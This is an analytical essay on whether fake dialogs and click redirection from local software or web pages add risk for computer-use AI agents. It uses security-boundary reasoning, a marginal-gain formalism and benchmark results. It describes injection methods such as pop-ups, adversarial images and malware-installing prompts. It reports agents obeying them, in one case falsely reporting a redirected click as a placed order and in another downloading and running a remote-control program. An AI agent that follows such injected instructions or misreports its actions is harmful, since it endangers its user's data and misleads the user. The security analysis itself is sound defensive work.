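# Does on-screen prompt injection from locally running software add risk beyond the compromise it presupposes?

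## What a computer-use agent sees and what local software can show it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, as a person would. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent carries it out by looking at screenshots and responding with clicks, typing or commands. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for agents on desktops, the web and phones, and gives ordering products, making reservations and filling out forms as typical tasks.

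A local program, meaning any software that runs on the device, whatever its permissions, can also put things on that screen, such as a window with a false warning. An agent that treats the warning as real may act on it with all the access its user has given it. One view is that this adds no danger, because an attacker who can run a program on the device can already do as much harm without the agent. Whether that is right depends partly on what reaches the agent from the screen and how much the program could have done alone.

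### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for its Claude models, describes the cycle, and OpenAI and Google document close variants. The model acts on the machine only through a program that the developer supplies. This program captures the display as an image and sends it to the model with the user's task. The model returns a request for an action, such as a left click at a pair of coordinates, which count pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The program turns the request into a real mouse click, captures the screen again and sends the new image to the model. The cycle repeats until the model requests no more actions. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent has to type "penguin" into a search box, so the model returns a click at x=405, y=157, where the box is, and then the text.

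A click of this kind targets a position on the screen rather than the object shown there. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy* that a command such as click(450,320) means nothing without its screenshot. Whatever is at those coordinates when the click arrives will receive it. A model can plan several actions from one screenshot, in what Anthropic calls a batch, so the last click in a batch may rely on a screenshot taken before the first.

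*SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting injected instructions in web pages, compresses the loop into one line for agents that work from screenshots alone:

$$a_t = \pi(p, h_t, x_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $\pi$ is the model. The prompt $p$ contains the developer's and the user's instructions, $x_t$ is the current screenshot, and $h_t$ is the history of all earlier screenshots and actions. An attacker who can draw on the screen at first controls only part of $x_t$. But each screenshot joins the history at the next step, so a false message can keep affecting the agent's choices after its window has closed.

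### Why a screenshot does not record who drew what

Programs on a modern desktop draw to off-screen surfaces, which the system combines into the image on the screen. Microsoft explains that Windows has done this since Vista, keeping the surfaces in video memory and combining them with a component called the Desktop Window Manager. Similarly, according to the Android Open Source Project's *SurfaceFlinger and WindowManager*, Android gives an app a surface to draw on but keeps the object that controls how the app appears on the display. The operating system therefore has a record of which program owns which window, but a screenshot copies only the finished image, which carries no record of which program drew what. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) describes the agent's input as a raw pixel array.

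The remaining cue is appearance, but a program controls every pixel inside its own window. It can draw a Windows shield, a browser's address bar or another company's logo. Such imitations can fool people too. Microsoft's *User Account Control* documentation warns that malware can collect passwords by faking the prompts Windows uses to request approval for administrator-level changes. Malware can also hide the real mouse pointer and show a displaced one, so that the user clicks Allow unintentionally. Microsoft's countermeasure is the secure desktop, a separate screen for the prompt where only trusted system processes can run. However, Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* acknowledges that malware can imitate the secure desktop's appearance. Clicking "Yes" on the imitation approves nothing by itself, but malware can capture a password typed into it.

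Some agents get more than screenshots. The system in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) pairs a screenshot channel, which "cannot address windows", with an accessibility channel (the kind of interface screen readers use) that can activate and close windows by title. That helps, but a program generally sets its own window titles. An agent that can run commands could query the operating system to find out which process owns a window, but nothing in the ordinary loop requires it to.

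For *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft team attacked OpenAI's Operator and several other agents. Among the basic design flaws they found was the lack of a record of where input came from. Anthropic's interface, for one, marks screenshots as tool results, separate from the user's request, so the conclusion in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) that an agent cannot distinguish on-screen text from a user's instruction is a little strong. But the model cannot tell from a screenshot which program put the text there.

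Some products limit which applications the agent can see. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the company's coding agent on macOS asks the user to approve each application it wants to control, and hides other visible applications while it works. OpenAI likewise limits its Codex agent to seeing and acting in apps the user allows. An unapproved program's window may therefore never reach the model. This protection fails when an approved application shows the false message, such as a browser with a hostile page open or an installer the user asked the agent to run.

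### Injection and redirection

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI system will process, so that the system follows them instead of its user's request. Chen and colleagues distinguish direct injection, which goes into the user's own prompt, from indirect injection, which goes into the agent's surroundings, such as web pages and files. On-screen injection is an indirect form that uses text or interface elements on the display to make an agent do something its user did not request. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page on agents in Windows, calls the wider problem cross-prompt injection. It lists interface elements as one place where the malicious instructions can be embedded, and data theft and malware installation as possible results. Anthropic tells developers that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in on-screen content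 even where they conflict with the user's instructions, and it runs classifiers over screenshots to catch such cases.

The planted material need not look like a command. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that it can work by persuading the agent or by catching its attention. Pop-ups are the plainest example. In experiments that *A Survey on Agentic Security* recounts, Zhang and colleagues showed agents pop-ups that a person would recognise and dismiss. The agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average across two test environments, and an instruction to ignore pop-ups did not help. AI companies have released much stronger models since Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, so the 86% is a poor guide to today's agents. The experiments are still useful for showing the mechanism, in which seeing a pop-up changes what the agent decides to do.

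In click redirection, the agent makes a sound decision about where to click, but someone changes what is at that point after the agent has looked at the screen. In Xu's definition, $T_{obs}$ is the moment of the screenshot and $T_{act}$ is the moment the click arrives, typically some seconds later because the model needs time to process the picture. The agent chooses a point $c$ because the element it wants, $e^*$, covers $c$ at $T_{obs}$. The click is redirected if a different element, $e_A$, which the attacker controls, covers $c$ at $T_{act}$. In Xu's example, the agent sees a shop's real "Place Order" button on a checkout page, sees nothing suspicious, and picks a point on the button. By the time the click arrives, another window has covered the button and receives the click. In Xu's trials, the agent then reported that it had clicked "Place Order".

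A quick way to tell the two apart is to imagine the screen frozen at the moment of the screenshot. An agent fooled by a fake dialog would still do the wrong thing, but one whose click was redirected would have placed the order as intended.

These attacks need different defenses. OpenAI's sample code checks the target's position again immediately before clicking, because the page may have changed since the approval, and the tool in *Hybrid Computer Use* rejects input that the agent planned from an outdated screenshot. These checks don't stop a fake dialog that stays on the screen. A model that is better at recognizing scams may resist the dialog, but that skill doesn't help when the screenshot was accurate and the screen changed afterward.

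### Permissions, and what counts as success

An operating system's permissions determine what a program can do, such as read certain files, record the screen or change system settings. The agent needs some permissions too. According to Anthropic's command-line guide, the user must grant Screen Recording on macOS so that Claude can see the display, and Accessibility so that it can click and type. The user also approves individual apps, and some of these approvals give the agent broad access. The guide describes terminal access as equivalent to shell access, which would let the agent run any command there, and warns that an agent with access to System Settings can change them.

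The starting rights of the attacker's program are the permissions it holds before the agent does anything. A same-user program runs without a sandbox and has the rights of the logged-in user's account. On an ordinary desktop, it can usually open the user's documents without asking, but it can't access everything on the machine. On Windows, for example, programs run without administrator rights unless an administrator approves them, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control Works*. A sandboxed app is confined by the operating system to fewer rights than the user's account has. Most phone apps are sandboxed, with access to their own data and whatever else the user has agreed to, such as photos or location.

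An agent may have more or less authority than the program trying to steer it. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. In Microsoft's agent workspace, a preview feature from late 2025, each agent instead runs under its own account and can request access to six common folders in the user's profile, such as Documents and Downloads. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when a caller with less authority tricks it into using its authority on the caller's behalf. Liu and colleagues trace the term to a 1988 paper by Hardy. The caller gains from the trick only if the deputy can do something that the caller cannot.

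Experiments mostly report the attack success rate instead, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal as the benchmark defines it. The rate depends heavily on that definition. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents described in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, simple injected texts diverted agents in up to 86% of cases (the match with the pop-up figure is a coincidence), but attackers reached their final goal in at most 17%. Either number could be reported as the success rate. One of Xu's measures counts a trial as a success when the click lands in a zone that the attacker controls, regardless of what follows.

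### The photo viewer

Suppose a user asks an agent to finish setting up a photo viewer. Partway through, a window appears with the message that setup cannot continue until the user turns off a security setting. The agent has permission to open the system settings, and the user is away from the computer.

The request seems plausible because legitimate software often stops during setup until someone changes a setting. Anthropic's own computer-use feature does this on macOS, showing a prompt with a link to the right settings pane and a button to try again. An agent that refused every such request would fail at many legitimate tasks.

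Now vary who drew the window, and keep the pixels the same.

The system dialog could be a picture on a web page that has been open in the browser since the download. In that case, the attacker has no program on the device and can do only what the browser allows a page to do. The page normally cannot open the user's documents, and it cannot change the setting.

Or a sandboxed app could have drawn it, perhaps a free game that the user installed last month. In this case, the attacker's code does run on the device, but the sandbox restricts it. It can read its own data and open a window, but it can't change the security setting.

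The window might also come from adware, software that makes money by showing advertisements or pushing further installations. Adware often comes bundled with something the user wanted, in this case the photo viewer. It commonly has the full rights of the user's account, but its maker may have no plan to steal anything and may only want the next installation to go through.

Last, it could be a program that runs as the same user and whose author wants whatever the account holds. The program can already read the user's documents and send them elsewhere. It may also be able to change the setting by itself, depending on the system and the setting.

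The agent has the same task, history and screenshot in all four cases, so it has no basis for treating them differently. If it switches the protection off in the settings each time, a benchmark that defines success as "the agent changed the setting" will count all four as successes. That result doesn't show in which cases the attacker gained something it did not have before.

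## The argument that the attacker has already won

According to the already-compromised argument, the photo viewer's fake dialog makes no real difference, because software that can draw it could have done the damage without an agent. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. To put a dialog on the agent's screen, an attacker must already run code on the device.
2. Code running on the device can do whatever the user can do.
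3. The agent can do nothing that the user's account cannot.
4. An attack adds risk only if it gives the attacker a new ability.

If all four premises are true, on-screen injection adds no risk beyond the compromise it presupposes. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion would hold even if agents obeyed every fake dialog they saw, an attack success rate of 100%. A developer who accepted the argument could stop testing agents against dialogs from local programs. A bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, could reject reports of such attacks without checking whether they work.

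The argument's premises are older than computer-use agents. They come largely from people at Microsoft and Google who regularly had to sort real vulnerabilities from mistaken reports.

### From the immutable laws to the airtight hatchway

In 2000, Scott Culp published an essay listing Microsoft's ten "immutable laws" of security. The first is that once a bad guy has persuaded you to run his program, "it's not your computer anymore". Microsoft told readers not to wait for a patch for such problems, because they result from the way computers work.

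In *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, Jesper Johansson checked the law against newer versions of Windows eight years later. On Windows 98, any program had full control of the machine. Later versions had more security boundaries, which are separations that the system's maker undertakes to enforce, so any way across one counts as a vulnerability. Johansson still thought the law held, because a program that an ordinary user starts can read that user's bank files, love letters and company documents without any special rights. If "your computer" means the data you keep on it, the program's author has the computer. Microsoft's *Ten Immutable Laws Of Security (Version 2.0)* uses the milder wording "not solely your computer anymore". The word "solely" matters because an attacker who shares a computer with its owner may lack some of the owner's powers.

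The premise about new abilities is central to a long series of posts by Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows at Microsoft for more than 30 years. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2006), Chen argued that a bug becomes a security hole only when it lets someone do something they normally couldn't. The title is a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a character trapped in an airlock has thought of an escape that works only from the other side of the door. Chen compares mistaken reports of security holes to a complaint that a burglar who is already inside a house could unlock its windows.

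Such reports still arrive. *Changing administrative settings* (Chen, 2026) describes one, which warned that an attacker could turn off two Windows security features by editing certain settings, but only an administrator can edit them. Chen had covered the same mistake in an earlier post.

Two of the reports resemble the situation of a computer-use agent. The one in *If they can run code, then they can run code* (2007) concerned a Windows option that moves the mouse pointer to the default button when a dialog box opens. The finder proposed a program that would create and destroy dialogs in a loop, pulling the pointer back each time, and called this hijacking the mouse. Chen agreed that it would work, but a program meant to annoy the user could just call the ordinary Windows function for moving the pointer. Likewise, a program that lures an agent into clicking a button gains nothing if it could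 have clicked the button itself.

*Creating an object on the other side of the airtight hatchway* (2017) discusses a report about Task Manager, the Windows tool for viewing and stopping programs. Windows let Task Manager restart itself with administrator rights without asking the user, and the user could then start other programs from it with the same rights. The person who reported this called it a trivial way around the usual approval prompt, and Chen asked in response who the victim was supposed to be.

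A user could be carrying out the steps on instructions from malware. Chen doubted that this was a valid victim, because malware that can get a user to follow instructions doesn't need Task Manager. It can instruct the user to run a program and say yes when Windows asks for permission. Alternatively, the malware could have got into the user's account some other way and be carrying out the steps itself, but then it can get no further than restarting Task Manager. A Windows feature called User Interface Privilege Isolation prevents programs without administrator rights from operating the windows of programs that have them, so the malware would already need the rights that the steps were meant to obtain.

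Chen's analysis is less reassuring when there is an agent on the machine, because an agent that believes a fake dialog is the victim who follows malware's instructions. Chen's objection shows that the attack doesn't need Task Manager, but malware may still gain a great deal by finding someone who will do what it asks. The second scenario also contains an exception to the premise that running code can do whatever the user can do. Malware in the user's account can't click around in the restarted Task Manager, though the user can. An agent without administrator rights would be blocked too, so this gap helps an attacker only if the agent has rights that the malware lacks.

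### Why Chrome and Edge exclude local attackers

Browser makers have turned similar reasoning into policy. The *Chrome Security FAQ*, from the open-source Chromium project behind Google's browser, places "physically-local attacks" outside Chrome's threat model, the set of attacks its makers try to prevent. The phrase covers attacks by people who have logged in as the user and by anyone who can run software with the rights of the user's account. Such an attacker can alter program files and settings, read any data the account owns and send it elsewhere. According to the FAQ, no application, including Chrome, can guarantee a defense against this.

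Chromium applies the same exclusion to infected machines, even when the attacker is remote. It reasons that code running as your account "can do anything you can do". This is the second premise almost word for word, but it applies less well to macOS, where programs need the user's permission for some actions.

Many other projects have adopted the rule. *not a security issue* (2026), an essay whose author collected about 500 software repositories with threat-model files, describes it as the most commonly borrowed exclusion in such policies. Chromium's developers now also give a version of it to AI agents that look for bugs in the browser. Their *Security for Agents* rules out attacks that assume local administrator access or need files planted on the machine beforehand.

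Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains the equivalent policy for Edge through common types of report. In one, someone has opened Edge's password database on their own computer and can see their own passwords. Edge encrypts the database, but Windows lets an ordinary program run code inside other programs at the same privilege level, including Edge, so malware can copy the passwords from memory as the browser retrieves them. Microsoft therefore describes the encryption as a deterrent rather than a hard security boundary. Others report that adding code to Edge's installation folder can make it misbehave, but anyone able to write to that folder has administrator rights and could do far worse.

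One report about planted files did have merit. Edge had been temporarily saving an installer in the user's Downloads folder, where websites can also place files. A file from a hostile site could run as code when someone later ran a program from that folder. The attacker started with no more access than any website has, and the fault was Edge's choice of folder.

Chromium's main reason for the exclusion, that Chrome can't defend itself, isn't enough to support the already-compromised argument, because a browser may have no defense against a program that could still gain something by attacking it. The FAQ's answers about AI features come closer to the fourth premise. Chromium says that when a web page gets Chrome's AI to produce links that leak information if the user follows them, the AI "does not add a new attack surface", because pages can supply such links anyway. It also says that controlling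 an AI feature's output is not a security issue by itself, and that the finder has to demonstrate some further harm to a user. Yet Chromium accepts reports of web pages that cause the AI to take harmful actions. The two positions are consistent, since a web page starts with few rights and an AI feature that acts for the user may have many more.

Some research on protecting agents also excludes local attackers. *Secure-CUA* (2026), which proposes a defense for computer-use agents, treats the browser and operating system as trusted. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) excludes attackers with direct access to the machine. Researchers have to limit their scope somewhere, so these exclusions are not evidence that the attacks are harmless.

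A company can also apply the exclusion too broadly. In 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported that the Windows version of Cursor, an AI coding tool, could run a malicious program if the user opened a project folder containing it. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor called the issue out of scope for its bounty program because the malicious file had to be in the folder already. But placing a file in a folder does not run it, so the attacker in Mindgard's report gained the ability to run code, which is a new ability by Chen's standard. In August 2026 Cursor changed the software so that the planted program no longer runs.

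### Where the argument is right

Suppose a program running under the user's account is designed to delete the user's tax records. It displays a dialog with a false warning that the folder is corrupt, and the agent, which is allowed to manage files, deletes the folder. The agent has made a bad mistake, but the program could have deleted the records itself, more quickly and with no chance that the agent would refuse. In *Reporting on what you could do*, Chen describes a similar use of an unnecessary component as "just adding style points".

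In a 2010 post from the airtight hatchway series, Chen imagines someone blaming Windows' file-deletion function because an application might pass it a file name from an untrusted source. The function does what the application tells it to, so any flaw is in the application, which let data cross a trust boundary without checking it. In the tax-records case, the dialog comes from a program with the full rights of the user's account, so its text crosses no trust boundary on its way to the agent. If the text had come from a web page or a sandboxed app, the flaw would be in the agent by Chen's reasoning.

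Malware has already tried to use agents for work it could largely do itself. In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a package for software developers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the malicious code scanned victims' computers, collected credentials and published them through the victims' own accounts. It also looked for installed command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and tried to run them without the usual approvals so they would help list sensitive files. It could start the tools directly, so it didn't need a fake dialog.

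*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* classifies this as a confused deputy attack. That label seems a poor fit, since the malware was already searching the same computers with its victims' permissions. The AI tools may have saved its developers some programming, but it is hard to identify a file that only the tools could have opened.

### The exception for privilege escalation

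In the same FAQ, Chromium makes an exception to its rule against local attacks. If a program can abuse Chrome or one of its components, such as the updater, "to perform a local privilege escalation", meaning that a program already running on the device obtains rights it did not have, Chromium may treat the flaw as a valid vulnerability. Updaters are a natural target because many of them can replace files that ordinary programs can't. A program that tricks such an updater into installing the wrong file can change parts of the system it couldn't change on its own.

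Chen allows for the same thing. In the 2006 post, he says that a bug that lets someone insert code into a program at a different security level can be a real hole, and he urges extreme care with Windows services, which run with elevated rights. In another post in the series, *Replacing an unsigned writable MSI package*, he discusses a finder who assumed that an attacker could overwrite a protected program file. Chen asks how the attacker would do this. An administrator could, but would gain nothing by it. If someone had loosened the file's protection, the system was already insecure. That leaves an attacker without administrator rights who tricks the system into replacing the file. Chen calls this case interesting, and complains only that the finder offered no such trick.

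An attacker's program could escalate its privileges by fooling a computer-use agent, but only if the agent has a right that the program lacks. Even a completely gullible agent is useless to an attacker who already holds all of its rights. Whether the agent has any extra rights depends on the operating system's rules and on what the user has approved, not on which model the agent is built on. The same test applies to software without AI, such as an updater, which can also be a confused deputy.

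The model still affects how often an attack works. Among agents with extra rights, one that refuses nearly every fake dialog is much safer than one that obeys half of them. A success rate measured on an agent without extra rights is some evidence of the agent's judgment but doesn't measure what the attacker stands to gain.

This explains how two engineers can both accept Chen's rule about new abilities and still disagree about on-screen injection. One may be thinking of malware with the full rights of the user's account, and the other of a free game in a sandbox. Stating what rights they each assume the software starts with would settle more of the dispute than another demonstration of a fooled agent.

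### Marginal gain as a set difference

The marginal gain of an attack is the harm an attacker can do with the agent that the same program could not do without it. Let $R(P)$ be the set of harmful outcomes that program $P$ can reach alone from its starting rights. Let $R(P,A)$ be the set it can reach when agent $A$ is also running and can see what $P$ displays. The marginal gain $G$ is what remains of the second set after taking away the first:

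$$G = R(P,A) \setminus R(P)$$

In this notation, the conclusion of the already-compromised argument is that $G$ is empty. Let $U$ be the set of harmful outcomes that the user could bring about from their account. If running code can do whatever the user can do, then $U \subseteq R(P)$. If the agent can do nothing that the account cannot, it adds only outcomes from $U$, so $R(P,A) \subseteq R(P) \cup U$. Since $U \subseteq R(P)$, the agent adds no harmful outcome that the program could not already bring about, and $G = \varnothing$. The first premise ensures that a program $P$ is on the device, and the fourth makes $G$ the measure of added risk.

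Now suppose that the program has less power than the user, while the agent still stays within the account. Then:

$$G \subseteq U \setminus R(P)$$

The attacker can gain at most what the user can do and the program can't. This may be a handful of protected actions if the program runs unsandboxed as the same user, but it can be most of what the account allows if the program is sandboxed. How much of this the attacker gets depends on what the user has let the agent do.

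Under this definition, an outcome is either in the set or not, regardless of how likely it is or how much work it takes, so $G$ leaves out any programming that the Nx attackers may have saved themselves. It also leaves out a better chance of escaping detection, unless the description of the outcome includes it. For example, deleting tax records and deleting them without triggering an antivirus alert are different outcomes, and a program might achieve only the first without the agent. Anyone who reports a marginal gain therefore has to say how finely they described the outcomes. A benchmark can then estimate the gain by running the attacker's program with and without the agent.

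In the photo-viewer example, the outcome of interest is that the security setting is off. The agent can open the system settings in every case, but changing some of them requires administrator rights. If the dialog is a picture on a web page, $P$ stands for the page, with the rights the browser gives it.

| Source of the dialog | Can it turn the setting off alone? | Can it do so through the agent? | Marginal gain includes the setting? |
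|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | No | Yes, if the agent may change the setting | Yes, if the agent may change it |
| Sandboxed game | No | Yes, if the agent may change the setting | Yes, if the agent may change it |
| Adware or malware with the user's rights, ordinary setting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adware or malware with the user's rights, setting needs administrator rights, agent lacks them | No | No | No |
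| Adware or malware with the user's rights, setting needs administrator rights, agent has them | No | Yes | Yes |

The already-compromised argument is right about the third row, the case its supporters usually have in mind. In the fourth row, the attack fails. The last row is Chromium's updater exception with an agent in place of the updater. The program can already read the user's documents and send them elsewhere, but it still gains something by fooling the agent.

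Adware and malware share their rows because the set $R(P)$ depends on a program's rights, not its maker's intentions. If the adware had the rights to change the setting, the marginal gain is empty, even if its maker would never have used those rights and the setting would have stayed on without the agent.

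## Does a dialog on screen mean the attacker is already running code?

A dialog on the agent's screen can come from three sources that look the same in a screenshot. A web page may have drawn it inside the browser. It may belong to a real installer that someone has opened but not yet given the permissions it requests. Or it may come from a program that was running before the agent began its task. The first premise of the already-compromised argument, that an attacker must have code running on the device before a dialog can appear, is clearly true only in the third case.

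### Dialogs that a web page draws

An attacker can put a picture on someone's screen with very little access and without running a program on their device. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), the study that reported the 86% click rate, lists three ways to do it: buying an advertising slot, planting a script in a vulnerable website, and emailing a clickable image. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested fake pop-ups placed in ad banners.

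The pop-ups in the 2024 study were crude. Each had a few words summarizing the user's request at the top, such as "UPDATE USERNAME TO THOMAS", then an instruction to click at certain coordinates, and a banner reading "OK" at the bottom. The researchers showed them to agents during 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. Agents working from desktop screenshots alone clicked the pop-up on 80% to 100% of the steps where one was in view, depending on which of five models they used. In the web tasks, where agents also received labels for the elements on the page, the range was 62% to 78%.

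The standard pop-up relied on the user's request, which an advertiser would not know. When the researchers had a language model guess the request from the screen, the rate fell from 93% to 54% for GPT-4 Turbo on desktop screenshots, and from 62% to 8% for GPT-4o on the web. A generic virus warning, which requires no guessing, had a rate of 90% in the desktop test and 1% in the web test.

The desktop figures are also weaker evidence against the first premise than they look. The researchers inserted the pop-ups into the agent's view wherever there was free space, which could be outside the browser window, where a web page normally can't draw. Clicking the pop-ups also did nothing. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which tests agents with pop-ups they can decline, points out that earlier pop-ups often could not be dismissed.

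*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim et al., 2025) is a more realistic test, in which real web pages display the attacks and the agents' actions take effect. Its 306 cases use replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case the user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses, and the page contains a visible request to do something else. The request appears as a pop-up on the first three sites and as a message or email on the other two. The attacker controls only content that outsiders can normally supply, such as a shop page or an email, and does not need to break into the platform.

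The table shows the percentage of cases in which each agent completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs. The computer-use agents could operate the whole machine, while the browser-use agents could use only the web.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
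| Browser use, GPT-5 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Browser use, GPT-4o | 87.7 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Browser use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Browser use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| Browser use, Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
| Browser use, DeepSeek V3 | 79.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defenses for the computer-use agents' lower rates. Those defenses may partly explain the difference, but the two kinds of agent also faced different cases. The browser-use agents mostly had to copy information from an online drive into a form or message, while the computer-use agents had tasks such as uploading and then deleting a local file.

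Agents were also more likely to follow a request that resembled their task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. This makes the photo viewer example more worrying, because a message about changing a setting fits naturally into the job of installing software.

None of the 306 attacks needs a program on the device at the start, yet 219 of them target the local machine, for example its files. In 27 of the pop-up cases, the attacker wants the agent to fetch and run a script. If that works, the attacker's code runs on the device, but only because the agent put it there.

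For a dialog on a web page, no single meaning of "running code" makes both premises true. Most web pages run scripts on the user's device, so a defender of the first premise could count those scripts as running code. The second premise would then be false, because the browser keeps a script in a tab from doing whatever the user can do. The second premise is more plausible if "running code" means running an ordinary program with the user's rights, but a web page can show a dialog without such a program.

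### Whether current agents still obey them

The models in the table are old. If newer agents ignored every dialog on a web page, the first premise would still be false, but the error would matter much less.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reran some of VPI-Bench's pages on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents started on the attacker's task in 1 of 30 trials with pop-ups and in 5 of 20 with emails or chat messages. Most of these attempts stopped at a real login page, which an attacker could have replaced with a fake one. The test included only 50 trials, and its attacks were written for older models.

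Larger tests also show low success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyzes a public competition in which 3.1% of attacks on computer-use agents succeeded overall, with 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection.

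Attackers can try more than once, though. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier 2026 model, working through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *SIR* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns from its failures and broke three leading computer-use agents that looked robust against fixed injections. In at least 87.5% of the successful attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

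Small open models do much worse. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups with everyday wording, such as a check that the visitor is human or a notice that a session has expired. The button's real destination was in the page's code but not in the screenshot. With no defense in place, an agent built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL completed the attacker's action in about 90% of runs. Where the button led straight to a download, the browser version of the agent requested the file in all 180 runs. A detector they trained on their own attack pages stopped every attack, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups in one setup and 77% in the other, so an agent using it would have trouble with many ordinary websites.

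The attacker doesn't need a dialog. In *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls one image on a web page and cannot run commands directly. The researchers optimized the image against each of five small open models to make an agent that saw it enter a particular terminal command. In 20.3% of 600 cases, the command ran and had its intended effect, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder. Optimizing the image required access to the model's internals, which an attacker would not normally have for a commercial model.

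A single attempt with a dialog on a web page is now unlikely to succeed against the best agents, but it still works routinely on some small ones.

### When the agent's own decision installs the program

Suppose the user asks the agent for a photo viewer, and a web page tells the agent that it must first install an extra component, which is malware. Before the agent responds, the attacker has only the rights of a web page. If the agent downloads the file, the attacker has a file on the disk, which does nothing until something opens it. If the agent opens the file, the attacker's code runs, typically with the rights of the user's account. If Windows then asks for administrator approval and the agent can give it, the program gets administrator rights as well.

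The attacker starts running code on the device only after the dialog appears, as a result of the agent's decisions. Someone who inspects the machine afterward will find an ordinary malware infection, but an argument about how much risk those decisions add can't assume the infection, because they caused it.

The same point follows from the definition of marginal gain. Let $W$ be the web page and $P$ the program that the agent installs. If the page can get the agent to install $P$, then every harmful outcome that $P$ can reach alone is one that the page can reach through the agent:

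$$R(P) \subseteq R(W,A), \quad \text{so} \quad R(P) \setminus R(W) \subseteq G$$

The marginal gain $G$ therefore includes everything the malware can do that a web page can't. $G$ is empty in the already-compromised argument only because $R(P)$ replaces $R(W)$ as the attacker's starting point.

If a real installer is already open, the answer depends on the type of installer. Many installers are programs, so their code is running by the time their window appears, and the first premise is true. Others are packages that the operating system's own installer opens, and most of their code doesn't run until someone clicks Install. Either kind may still lack the permission it is requesting. If the agent grants it, the attacker gains whatever that permission adds, even though part of the compromise came earlier.

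Who opened the installer also matters. If the user opened it before handing over to the agent, the attacker started with the rights that came with opening it. If the agent found, downloaded and opened it because of a message on a page, the attacker gained those rights through the injection. If the user chose that exact program and told the agent to install it, the agent did what the user asked, and any harm, however serious, didn't require an injection.

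Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* demonstrated the whole sequence in October 2024, days after Anthropic released its first computer-use feature. The attacker started with only a web page, which contained a short request to download and launch a "Support Tool". Claude had refused some earlier versions of the attack as unsafe, but when it visited this page, it downloaded the file. It searched the disk when it couldn't find the file, then made the file executable and ran it. The program connected to the researcher's server, which could then control the machine remotely.

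Recent evidence of the same kind comes mainly from coding agents, which read text from files and commands more than from the screen. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 was asked to summarize a software project that contained only a simple description file. In some of ten trials, the agent ran untrusted code without asking. In two, it inspected the code more carefully and refused, and safety classifiers reacted in four. The researcher thought Fable 5 was probably harder to fool than Claude Opus 4.8.

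Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0din team that is closer to the photo viewer case. A developer asks the agent to set up a project whose files look clean. The setup stops with an error, the first step in tricking the agent into installing malware. A developer following the same instructions by hand might also have been tricked, but the malware was not running when the agent started work.

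These demonstrations don't show how often on-screen dialogs fool an agent, and a coding agent may be easier or harder to fool than one that works from screenshots. Saban's results suggest that the difference can be large. The models that resisted nearly all of the web attacks yet followed malicious instruction files in a coding test included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did so in up to 40 of 40 trials.

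### When the program was running all along

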